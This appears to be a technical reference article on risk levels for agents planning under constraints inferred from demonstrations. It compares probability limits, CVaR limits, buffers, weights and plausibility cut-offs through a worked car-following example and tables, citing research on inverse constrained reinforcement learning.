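# Choosing the risk level when an agent plans with constraints it has inferred: the trade-off between reward and violations

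## Background: planning with constraints learned from examples

Planning with inferred constraints is a problem in artificial intelligence and robotics in which an agent pursues a goal while staying within limits that nobody has written down for it. The agent infers these constraints from demonstrations of acceptable behaviour or from people's feedback. Because the examples are finite, it ends up with several possible constraints and a probability for each, which together form its posterior. The planner also needs a risk level, δ, which is the largest probability of breaking the constraint that it may accept. The confidence level is 1 − δ. Raising δ lets the agent collect more reward but also break the true constraint more often. Lowering δ reduces both reward and violations, and can leave no workable plan.

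### Maximising reward under a constraint

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, which earns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's task as

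$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

The factor γ, between zero and one, gives later steps less weight, and ε is a budget for the total cost. If costs are never negative and ε is zero, no run may incur any cost, which makes the constraint hard. If ε is above zero, the constraint is soft, and some runs may exceed the budget as long as the average stays within it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) states the hard version directly, requiring the agent to satisfy the constraint with probability one at every step. The budget ε is part of the constraint and sets how much cost it tolerates, whereas δ sets how sure the agent must be that it is obeying the constraint, whatever the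 constraint turns out to be.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward is not always a substitute for a constraint, because a penalty that explains the expert's behaviour in one task may be too small in another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A short route through a certain spot earns 10 points, a detour around it earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. Forbidding the spot explains this, and so does a penalty there of slightly more than one point, 1 + η. If the task changes so that the detour earns only 9 − 2η, the short route is still worth 9 − η after the penalty, so the penalised agent takes the short route while the constrained agent still takes the detour.

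### Inferring the constraint from an expert

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner knows the reward and infers the constraints by watching an expert who earns as much reward as those constraints permit. The intuition in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) is that if the expert passed up behaviour that would have earned a high reward, a constraint probably forbids it.

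The learner has to know the reward, because otherwise many pairs of reward and constraint would explain the same behaviour (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The reward may be a generic goal, such as reaching the destination quickly, or it may be learned from earlier observation. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from the way people walked later.

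Scobee and Sastry also supplied the formula on which much of the later work builds. They assume that the expert is good but noisy, so that better-paid trajectories are exponentially more likely, and that the expert never breaks the constraint. For a candidate constraint $C$ and a set $D$ of $N$ demonstrated trajectories ξ, in a world without randomness, the likelihood is

$$P(D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi\in D} e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\mathbf{1}[\xi \text{ obeys } C],$$

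where $R(\xi)$ is the trajectory's total reward, β measures how closely the expert sticks to maximising it, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over every trajectory that $C$ permits. A constraint that rules out something the expert did gets a likelihood of zero. A constraint that rules out an attractive route the expert never took shrinks $Z(C)$ and so raises the likelihood. Bayes' rule then turns likelihoods into a posterior, and if all candidates start out equally probable the two are proportional.

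In the two-route example with β set to one, the noisy expert would take the 9-point detour about 27% of the time without a constraint and every time with the short route forbidden. If the odds start even, one demonstration of the detour raises the probability of the constraint to 79%, three raise it to 98%, and five raise it to 99.9%.

Control engineers use a similar method, inverse optimal control, which looks for constraints under which the expert's path satisfies the mathematical conditions for an optimum. According to Zhang and colleagues, it needs few demonstrations but typically assumes that the learner already knows the equations of motion and the general form of the constraint. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning does not make those assumptions, but it usually requires extra exploration, some of it unsafe.

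### Why the answer is a posterior

Even in the easy case above, the probability never reaches 100%. A bigger problem is that when an expert doesn't take an action, that is usually very weak evidence that the action is forbidden. If the example had a third route worth 5 points, a nearly optimal expert would almost never choose it, whether or not it was forbidden. Once the short route is ruled out, five demonstrations of the detour would raise the probability that the 5-point route is forbidden only from 50% to 52%.

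Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build their method around this asymmetry. An untaken path that earns more reward than the expert's must break the constraint somewhere, while one that earns less gives no reason to extend the constraint. They therefore recover the whole set of constraints that fit the expert's behavior rather than trying to pick out a single true one. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) describes a case where picking constraints one at a time went wrong. Using 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid world, the algorithm added constraints in order of how much they improved the likelihood. The gains fell off after the fourth constraint. The fifth was still correct, but for the sixth the algorithm chose a cell on the edge of the demonstrated area and missed the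 real constraints beyond it.

A learner can fill such gaps only with assumptions. Maximising likelihood alone favours forbidding more, since forbidding a route the expert did not take can only shrink $Z(C)$. Kim and colleagues warn that this typically produces a constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do. They therefore use demonstrations of many different tasks, which together show more of what is permitted. Scobee and Sastry instead look for a small set of constraints that explains the behaviour. This preference may be sensible, but it biases the learner towards permitting whatever the expert had no reason to try.

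Early methods returned a single best constraint. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the full posterior over constraints, partly so that a planner could guard against violating constraints that had not been ruled out. A posterior does not help much if the planner uses only its average. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that an average constraint is not guaranteed to be at least as strict as the true one. Their method lets the user set a confidence level and uses the matching quantile of the posterior instead.

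### Uncertainty about the constraint and randomness in the world

Uncertainty about the constraint is epistemic: it comes from limited data, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, which more demonstrations cannot remove. For example, a driver who knows the rules of the road perfectly can still hit a patch of ice. Xu and Liu find that both kinds affect constraint inference. Random transitions can make a policy exceed a limit it has learned correctly, and scarce demonstrations make the estimated limit wrong in unfamiliar situations.

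Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, built a driving task in which a short route through three hazard cells earns more reward on average than a longer, safe detour, but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. The agent learns from a fixed record with a limited number of observations of each hazard cell. If the three cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about one time in ten, so five observations of a cell will include no crash 59% of the time. When the record held no crash, an agent that trusted the recorded frequencies estimated the danger at zero and took the short route, even though its objective was to avoid bad outcomes. An agent that planned against every crash probability still plausible on the evidence never crashed. More observations would correct the first agent's estimate, but would not make the short route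 safer.

When constraints are inferred, a planner can reduce the caution that epistemic uncertainty requires by obtaining more demonstrations. Subramanian and colleagues note that with more expert trajectories, the agent can adopt a looser constraint at the same confidence level. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) samples from the posterior to find what the existing demonstrations leave uncertain, then requests new ones that would resolve that uncertainty.

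### A car that must keep its distance

A car is following another on a motorway and must keep a gap of at least $G$ metres, but it does not know $G$. The safe distance depends on speed, traffic and weather, so we hold those fixed and treat $G$ as one number. From watching skilled drivers, the car has formed a Normal posterior for $G$ with a mean of 20 m and a standard deviation of 4 m. Holding a gap of $g$ metres earns a reward of $-g$ points. The car cannot hold a gap above 35 m, because other cars cut in. We also assume that it holds its chosen gap exactly, so the only uncertainty is about the constraint.

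A car that plans for the average constraint keeps a distance of 20 m, and by its own posterior it has a 50% chance of being too close. Roughly four times as many equally informative demonstrations would halve the standard deviation to 2 m, so a safety margin of one standard deviation would reduce the reward by two points instead of four.

The Normal distribution is a simplification. Under Scobee and Sastry's rule, a constraint may not contradict any demonstration, so a strict posterior would give zero probability to any minimum gap longer than the shortest one a driver kept. A smooth tail fits better if the car measures other drivers' gaps imperfectly, or if good drivers sometimes follow too closely.

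The inferred gap also depends on the vehicle used in the demonstrations. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) showed that constraint inference recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, a larger set than the states in which failure has already happened. For the car, that boundary is the distance below which braking no longer prevents a collision, which depends on the brakes. Demonstrations by drivers of light cars yield a posterior over distances that are too short for a loaded van, and this error can't be detected from the posterior alone.

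### Risk level, quantile, CVaR and violation rate

The posterior violation probability of a plan is the chance that it breaks the constraint, averaged over the constraints that the agent still considers possible. The risk level δ caps it:

$$P(\pi \text{ breaks the constraint}\mid D)=\sum_C P(C\mid D)\,P(\pi \text{ breaks } C)\;\le\;\delta .$$

The first factor in the sum represents uncertainty about the constraint, and the second represents randomness in the world. In the car example, the second factor is always zero or one because a fixed gap is either long enough or not. A gap of 24 m is one standard deviation above the mean, so its posterior violation probability is 16%.

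A quantile, which the finance literature calls value-at-risk or VaR, expresses the same limit in the units of the problem. It is the smallest value that a loss $L$ exceeds with probability at most δ:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(L)=\min\{x : P(L\le x)\ge 1-\delta\}.$$

Let $L$ be the required gap. When δ is 16%, the quantile is 24 m, so capping the violation probability at 16% is equivalent to requiring a gap of at least 24 m.

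The quantile does not depend on how far beyond it the bad cases lie. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, does. It is the average outcome within the worst fraction τ of cases, the tail fraction:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L)=\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du .$$

In the car's posterior, the worst 16% of possible requirements average 26.1 m, about two metres more than the quantile. CVaR is the plain average when τ is one and approaches the worst case as τ approaches zero.

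Those three quantities come from the agent's beliefs. The violation rate comes from what happens. It is the share of $n$ actual runs that break the true constraint:

$$\text{violation rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ breaks the true constraint}].$$

The violation rate on any one road need not be close to δ. A car that holds 24 m never breaks a true requirement of 22 m, but it breaks one of 25 m on every run. A violation rate of 16% would appear only across many roads whose true requirements were spread as the posterior predicts.

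### Which direction is cautious

Here a smaller δ or τ is always more cautious. Other work uses different conventions, and a parameter's name doesn't reliably show which direction is more cautious. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) use "confidence level" for two parameters, one more cautious when larger and the other when smaller. They also describe their CVaR as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, although their formula averages the worst 1 − α. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same formula.

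| Work | Setting | More cautious when | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Löhr and colleagues | τ, for CVaR | smaller | τ |
| Xu and Liu | α, "confidence level", for CVaR | smaller | τ = α |
| Chow and colleagues | α, "confidence level", for CVaR | larger | τ = 1 − α |
| Chow and colleagues | β, "confidence level", for the violation probability | smaller | δ = β |
| Subramanian and colleagues | λ, "confidence level", for the inferred constraint | larger | δ = 1 − λ |

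Confusing the two conventions for α can cause a large error. Suppose an engineer uses CVaR to plan the car's gap, but puts α = 0.05 from Xu and Liu's convention into Chow and colleagues' formula. The engineer wants the average over the worst 5% of requirements, which is 28.3 m. The formula instead gives the average over the worst 95%, which is 20.4 m. At that distance, the car has a 46% chance of following too closely.

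## Establishing what the risk setting controls

Two planners running at "5% risk" can keep different distances from the car in front, because the phrase can refer to at least five settings. A number that is cautious for one setting can be permissive for another. To compare the settings, let $X$ be the amount by which a plan exceeds the constraint, so that a violation means $X>0$. For the car, $X=G-g$, where $G$ is the required gap and $g$ is the gap the planner keeps.

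### Limits on probability and on CVaR

The most direct setting is the risk level δ, which caps the posterior probability of a violation: $P(X>0\mid D)\le\delta$. Control engineers call this a chance constraint. At δ = 1 the constraint has no effect. As δ approaches zero, the plan has to satisfy every constraint that the posterior has not ruled out. At δ = 5%, the car must keep a distance of 26.6 m, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the average requirement.

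A CVaR limit applies to the average excess in the worst cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X)\le 0 .$$

Under a CVaR limit with τ = 1, the car must meet the constraint on average, and it keeps 20 m. As τ approaches zero, it must meet the constraint in the worst case. At τ = 0.05, it keeps the 28.3 m calculated earlier, where its posterior violation probability is about 2%. To keep 26.6 m, it would have to set τ to 0.125.

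At the same percentage, a CVaR limit is at least as strict as a probability limit. $\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau$ is an average of quantiles, the smallest of which is $\mathrm{VaR}_\tau$. If the average is zero or less, $\mathrm{VaR}_\tau$ is too, so the chance of a violation is at most τ. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) proves this for a planner tested on a simulated robot arm that has to slide a box into a slot whose position is only roughly known.

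The posterior determines how much stricter the CVaR limit is than the probability limit. Suppose the car assigns 96% probability to a required gap of 20 m and 4% to one of 34 m. A 5% probability limit allows a gap of 20 m, while a 5% CVaR limit requires 31.2 m. The extra 11.2 m leaves the posterior violation probability at 4% but reduces the size of the possible violation from 14 m to 2.8 m. That may be worthwhile if being slightly too close is much less dangerous than being far too close, but it has no benefit if every violation is equally bad.

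CVaR also depends on the units of $X$. Enwerem and colleagues use a safety margin that is the smallest of three quantities, a distance and two forces. Measuring the distance in millimetres instead of metres would not change the chance of a violation, but it could change the CVaR and therefore which plans pass.

Comparing risk settings by their numbers alone can be misleading. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) writes the same decision problem with a probability limit and with a CVaR limit. Its drug-dose example uses a confidence level of 80% for the probability limit and 70% for the CVaR limit. With a Normal posterior like the car's, the CVaR limit would be stricter despite its lower confidence level, requiring a gap of 24.6 m rather than 23.4 m.

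### Weights, buffers and cut-offs

A planner can also add CVaR to its objective as a penalty. Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, minimise

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}[J]+\omega\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X),$$

where $J$ is the cost of the plan. At ω = 0 only the cost counts, and at ω = 1 only the tail risk does. They prove that raising ω never increases the CVaR of the best plan and never lowers its expected cost.

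However, the weight is not a probability, and its effect depends on the units of the cost. In the car example, each extra metre adds one point of cost and takes one metre off the CVaR. Any weight below one half therefore makes the car drive as close as it can, and any weight above one half makes it keep the maximum distance of 35 m. No weight makes 26.6 m the single best choice. If each metre added two points of cost, the threshold would be two thirds. Most problems are less extreme, because each further gain in safety adds more cost than the last, but the user still has to find the right weight by trial. Lefringhausen and colleagues adjust theirs until the plan meets a separate probability limit.

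Another option is a buffer of $k$ standard deviations:

$$\mathbb{E}[X]+k\,\mathrm{SD}(X)\le 0 .$$

At $k=0$ the car keeps a 20 m gap, and a larger $k$ makes it more cautious, with no upper limit. If the posterior is Normal, $k=1.645$ corresponds to a 5% risk. Without that assumption, the same $k$ guarantees only that the risk is at most 27%. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which says that the chance of a random quantity lying at least $k$ standard deviations above its mean is at most $1/(1+k^2)$. To guarantee a risk of at most $\delta$ for any distribution, $k$ has to be $\sqrt{1/\delta-1}$, which is 4.36 for $\delta=0.05$. That requires a gap of 37.4 m, which is more than the car can hold.

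In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use Cantelli's inequality to train agents under a probability limit. They note that any policy that passes the Cantelli test at a given percentage also meets the CVaR limit, and any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the probability limit. Their standard deviation measures how much the cost varies from run to run, whereas the car's measures uncertainty about the constraint, so a buffer based on one does not protect against the other.

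The fifth setting is a cut-off on how plausible a constraint must be to count. The plan must satisfy every constraint $C$ for which

$$P(C\mid D)\ge\kappa\,\max_{C'}P(C'\mid D).$$

At κ = 1 the agent respects only the most probable constraint, and as κ approaches zero it respects them all. At κ = 5%, the car respects every gap whose probability density is at least 5% of the peak, so it keeps a distance of 29.8 m.

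The cut-off should be relative to the most probable constraint. Suppose the car instead ignored every gap with a probability below 1%. It would keep 28 m if it listed the possible gaps in whole metres, but in steps of 10 cm no gap would reach 1%, and it would ignore them all. Even a relative cut-off does not limit the total probability of the constraints the planner ignores. If one constraint has a probability of 40% and sixty others have 1% each, setting κ to 5% discards all sixty and leaves up to a 60% chance of a violation.

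A low enough cut-off can keep the true constraint under consideration. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability, however much data arrives. This is because data that the true theory generates seldom counts heavily against it. A cut-off below that level therefore retains the true theory with at least the same probability, but it may have to be very low. With 100 equally probable candidates at the start and δ at 5%, it has to be under 0.05%.

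| Setting | Permissive end | Cautious end | Car's gap at 5% | Posterior violation probability at that gap | Value that gives 26.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limit, δ | 1 | 0 | 26.6 m | 5% | 5% |
| CVaR limit, τ | 1 | 0 | 28.3 m | 2% | 12.5% |
| Plausibility cut-off, κ | 1 | 0 | 29.8 m | 0.7% | 26% |
| Buffer, k, from Cantelli's inequality | 0 | no maximum | 37.4 m (k = 4.36) | below 0.001% | k = 1.645 |
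| Weight on a CVaR penalty, ω | 0 | 1 | as close as possible | almost 100% | none |

Some methods apply the setting to something other than a plan's excess. For example, Subramanian and colleagues use a confidence level to select a quantile of a Beta distribution over the probability that a trajectory is safe.

### Risk per step and risk per run

A risk limit can apply to each step or to the whole run. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

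Errors about the constraint are not independent across steps. At a gap of 29.3 m, the car has a 1% posterior probability of being too close. Since it holds that gap throughout, it is too close either at all 100 steps or at none, so the chance of a violation over the whole run is still 1%.

A planner that does not model how errors are related can fall back on Boole's inequality, which bounds the chance that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their chances. To keep the total risk below 5% over 100 steps, it can allow each step a risk of 0.05%. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) calls such an even split simple but generally conservative, and *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) also describes a baseline that uses Boole's inequality as conservative. With this split, the car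 would have to keep a distance of 33.2 m instead of 26.6 m, and would lose 6.6 points to guard against independent errors that it does not face.

Dividing the risk allowance unevenly can waste less of it. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), a racing car saves more time by taking a risk at a corner than by taking the same risk on a straight, so the planner chooses both the path and how to divide the allowance along it.

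Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, avoid the split. They learn the constraint as a Gaussian process, which models the constraint's value at each location with a Normal distribution and describes how values at different locations are correlated. Their planner uses these correlations to compute the chance that a whole trajectory is safe and compares that chance with δ directly.

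Each time an agent replans, the new plan may come with a new risk allowance. The robot arm that Enwerem and colleagues simulate makes a new plan every 50 milliseconds. If each plan is safe with a probability of at least 90%, Boole's inequality guarantees only a 10% chance that nine plans in a row are all safe, and it gives no guarantee for ten plans, which cover half a second. Enwerem and colleagues point out that the bound is probably too pessimistic, since successive plans overlap.

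*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) gives an example where the total risk exceeds the limit. A car has to get through two curves as fast as possible with at most a 10% chance of crashing. It first plans to drive at a speed of 100 in the first curve and 70 in the second, which uses the full 10% on the first curve. If it gets through that curve safely, it replans with a new 10% limit and raises its speed in the second curve to 90. A planner that used the full 10% both times would have a 19% chance of crashing.

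This can also happen with a single unknown constraint if the agent learns from its successes. Suppose the car that keeps 26.6 m learns that this was far enough, then applies the 5% limit to its updated posterior. It can now reduce the gap to 25.2 m. If it keeps succeeding and repeats this, its tenth choice is 21.0 m. Under the original posterior, a car following this procedure has a 40% chance of breaking the constraint within ten choices, even though each plan met the 5% limit.

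With CVaR, the planner can likewise apply the setting once to the total cost or again at every stage. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) applies it at every stage, so each stage's tail average already includes the tail averages of later stages. The resulting value is at least as large as a single CVaR of the total cost, so a limit on it is at least as strict. However, the policy that is best at the start remains best as new data comes in, which a single CVaR does not ensure.

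### An earlier design with two settings

Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL, shows why it matters which setting a sweep varies. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, deal with an agent that is unsure of the reward rather than the constraint. It has a posterior over reward functions $R$, usually inferred from demonstrations, and looks for the policy that maximises

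$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)] .$$

Here ψ is either the policy's return or its return minus the demonstrator's. Low values are bad, so CVaR is the average over the lowest values of ψ. At λ = 1 the agent considers only the average of ψ, and at λ = 0 only its CVaR. The second setting, α, determines how far into the tail CVaR is measured, with τ = 1 − α. Lefringhausen and colleagues use the same two letters in the opposite directions. A larger value of their λ, which is ω/(1 − ω), makes the agent more cautious, as does a smaller value of their α, which is a probability limit.

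Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory that can either replace a machine's parts at high cost or do nothing and risk damage of unknown cost. They used 2,000 sampled reward functions, fixed α at 0.99 and varied λ. At λ = 1 the factory never replaced anything, because doing nothing was cheaper on average. At λ = 0 it always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of younger ones. Along the frontier between these policies, a small loss in expected return gave a large improvement in CVaR.

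In a second test, with α fixed at 0.95, the agent saw one demonstration that suggested a preference for white cells over red ones but did not show how bad red cells were. When ψ was the return relative to the demonstrator, the agent at λ = 0 avoided red cells completely. When ψ was the return itself, the agent at λ = 0 took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the shortcut ended the task sooner. The most cautious policy therefore depended on the choice of ψ, even with α and λ unchanged.

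The value of λ means little unless α is fixed. Suppose λ is one half and the car loses 10 points for every metre by which it is too close, on top of the usual point per metre of gap. The best gap is 27.3 m with a tail fraction of 20%, 29.4 m with 5%, and 31.5 m with 1%. The posterior violation probability falls from 3.3% to 0.2% with λ unchanged. Changing α also changes what a BROIL frontier measures, since one of its axes is CVaR at that α.

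Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to continuous movements and unknown dynamics by training the policy step by step. In one of their tasks, a robot could cross grey regions that were slightly beneficial on average but carried a 5% chance of a large penalty. The policy trained at λ = 0 was worse than the one at λ = 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR. An exact solution at λ = 0 would have the best CVaR available, so training failed to find it. Javed and colleagues attribute this to an excessive focus on the tail. They report their main results at λ = 0.8 for collecting rubbish, 0.15 for a reaching arm and 0.3 for a boxing game. For rubbish collection and boxing, they chose the λ that worked best, so those scores are somewhat higher than a user should expect from a value chosen in advance.

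Enwerem and colleagues use separate CVaR levels for performance and safety, but they raised both together from 50% to 95%. The robot's success rate rose from 55% to 82%, and the share of trials in which the box hit something fell from 27% to zero. These figures are rough because each setting had only 11 trials, and the effects of the two levels can't be separated. The planner also had only 16 posterior samples, so its "worst 10%" was two samples and its "worst 5%" was one.

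### What to check before comparing two risk levels

Before comparing risk levels from two papers or products, a reader needs the following information about each:

- The formula in which the number appears, and which direction is more cautious.
- Whether the probabilities describe uncertainty about the constraint, randomness in the world, or both. If the uncertainty is about the reward, as in BROIL, the setting does not limit constraint violations at all.
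- What counts as a violation. For CVaR, this includes how the planner measures the size of a violation, and in what units.
- Whether the limit covers a step, a plan or a whole run, how the planner combines risks across steps, and whether replanning renews the allowance.
- The assumed shape of the posterior or, if the planner works from samples, how many it uses. Estimating a 1% tail from 16 samples means looking at the single worst one.
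- Whether the software enforces the limit or only penalises plans that exceed it. Enwerem and colleagues prove their guarantee for a strict limit, but their program uses a penalty and so does not inherit the guarantee.
- The values of all the other settings, and whether the developers chose the risk level before or after seeing the results.

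## Working out the curve before running anything

The caution–violation frontier is the curve of reward against violation rate as the risk setting varies and everything else stays fixed. A developer can predict much of its shape from the planning problem alone. The prediction shows which risk settings are worth testing, and a measured curve that contradicts it points to a fault in the planner or the measurement.

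### What a stricter limit must do

Let $\Pi_\delta$ be the set of plans whose posterior violation probability is at most δ. Any plan that passes at 1% also passes at 5%, so tightening the limit can only remove plans. The best reward among those that remain cannot be higher than before:

$$\delta'<\delta\;\Rightarrow\;\Pi_{\delta'}\subseteq\Pi_{\delta}\;\Rightarrow\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\delta'}}\mathbb{E}[R(\pi)]\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\delta}}\mathbb{E}[R(\pi)].$$

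This holds for any posterior and any environment. It also holds for a CVaR limit, because averaging over a smaller worst fraction never gives a lower excess. But $R$ is the reward the agent's model predicts. If the model is wrong, the reward the agent actually earns can rise as the limit tightens.

Tightening a probability limit can't raise the posterior violation probability either, unless plans tie on reward. Suppose the limit moves from 5% to 1%. If the best plan at 5% has at most a 1% chance of a violation, it is still allowed and still the best. Otherwise, the planner has to replace it with a plan that meets the 1% limit, so the chance of a violation falls. If two plans are equally rewarding, the planner might happen to pick the riskier one at the stricter limit.

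The same reasoning applies to the nested limits described earlier. At a given percentage, the best reward is lowest under the Cantelli test, higher under the CVaR limit and highest under the probability limit, though any of them may tie. When Tangri and Calliess varied the threshold of their Cantelli test for an agent crossing a simulated frozen lake, the agent's violation probability settled at between a quarter and a half of each threshold. A frontier plotted against the threshold would therefore overstate how often the agent violated the constraint.

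Two calculations locate the ends of the curve. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, suggest first finding the highest-reward plan regardless of safety and the safest plan regardless of reward. If the highest-reward plan meets the risk limit, the limit has no effect. If the safest plan fails it, no plan can meet it.

### Why more weight on CVaR cannot raise it

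Some planners penalise risk instead of limiting it, so the set of available plans never shrinks. For the weighted objective of Lefringhausen and colleagues, the ordering follows from two inequalities. Dividing the objective by 1 − ω turns it into

$$C(u)+\lambda R(u),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\omega}{1-\omega},$$

where $C(u)$ is now the expected cost of plan $u$ and $R(u)$ is the CVaR of its excess over the constraint.

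Take two weights, $\lambda_1<\lambda_2$, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the best plans at each. Neither plan can beat the other at the other's own weight:

$$C(u_2)+\lambda_2R(u_2)\le C(u_1)+\lambda_2R(u_1),$$
$$C(u_1)+\lambda_1R(u_1)\le C(u_2)+\lambda_1R(u_2).$$

Adding the two cancels the costs and leaves

$$(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\,\big(R(u_2)-R(u_1)\big)\le 0 .$$

The first factor is positive, so $R(u_2)\le R(u_1)$, which means that more weight never raises the CVaR. Rearranging the second inequality then gives

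$$C(u_1)-C(u_2)\le\lambda_1\big(R(u_2)-R(u_1)\big)\le 0,$$

so more weight never lowers the expected cost. At ω = 1 the planner ignores cost altogether. Its plan then has the lowest CVaR available, and the second inequality still settles the question of cost.

The proof holds whatever $C$ and $R$ measure. Schmid and colleagues prove the same ordering with the violation probability in place of CVaR, so if a planner penalises violation probability directly, raising the penalty weight never increases that probability. The proof also works when $C$ and $R$ are averages over a finite number of posterior samples, as long as the planner uses the same samples at every weight. If it draws new samples each time, the terms no longer cancel, and a small reversal in the curve may be sampling noise.

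### Where the ordering fails

When the planner penalises CVaR, the violation probability can rise as the weight λ increases. Suppose the car can choose between two roads. The first has a cost of 20 points and a 3% chance of following 20 m too closely. The second has a cost of 22 points and a 10% chance of following 1 m too closely. In all other cases the car exactly meets the requirement. With a tail fraction of 5%, the CVaR is 12 m on the first road and 1 m on the second. Once λ passes 2/11, or about 0.18, the car switches to the second road. The switch lowers the CVaR and raises the cost, consistent with the proof, but it also raises the posterior violation probability from 3% to 10%.

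What CVaR does provide is a ceiling. Write ν for the posterior violation probability. Lefringhausen and colleagues show that if a plan's CVaR is at most $-m$, for some positive margin $m$, then

$$\nu\le\tau\Big(1-\frac{m}{M}\Big),$$

where $-M$ is a value that the quantile $\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(X)$ stays above for every available plan. More weight can only widen the margin and lower the ceiling, but the true probability may move either way beneath it. The ceiling can also be loose. With τ at 5%, a car that keeps 30 m has a CVaR of −1.7 m, and $M$ is about 8.4 m. The formula caps its violation probability at 4.0%, while the actual figure is 0.6%.

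The ordering also requires the planner to find the best plan at each weight. On complicated problems, numerical solvers often stop at a plan that is only better than similar plans, such as the best path on one side of an obstacle. If the solver picks the safer side at a low weight and the riskier side at a higher one, the CVaR rises. Javed and colleagues saw something similar in the robot they trained, whose CVaR was worse with all the weight on CVaR than with 80% on it. Pooling every plan found during the sweep and choosing the best of the pool at each weight partly fixes this. Each choice is then the best from one fixed set, so the two inequalities hold again.

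These calculations describe the posterior, and the true constraint may behave differently. Suppose a robot can leave a room by either of two doors, and it assigns a 10% probability to the nearer door being off limits and 4% to the farther one. With the risk limit δ at 10%, it uses the nearer door, and with δ at 5%, the farther one. If only the farther door is actually off limits, tightening the limit raises the violation rate from zero to 100%. Across many rooms where doors were off limits as often as the posterior predicts, the same change would lower the rate from 10% to 4%. Lefringhausen and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee requires a corresponding assumption, that the true system is a random draw from the prior.

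### The car's curve

For the car, a longer gap is always safer, so the curve can be calculated exactly. With a Normal posterior, the shortest gaps that satisfy the two kinds of limit are

$$g_\delta=20+4z_\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_\tau=20+4\,\frac{\varphi(z_\tau)}{\tau},$$

where $z_\delta$ is the number of standard deviations that a Normal quantity exceeds with probability δ, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The reward is minus the gap.

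| δ or τ | Gap under a probability limit | Gap under a CVaR limit | Implied price of a violation, probability limit | Cost of halving δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0 m | 23.2 m | 10 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.1 | 25.1 m | 27.0 m | 23 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 26.6 m | 28.3 m | 39 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.01 | 29.3 m | 30.7 m | 150 points | 1.0 points |
| 0.001 | 32.4 m | 33.5 m | 1,190 points | 0.8 points |
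| below about 0.00009 | no plan | no plan | – | – |

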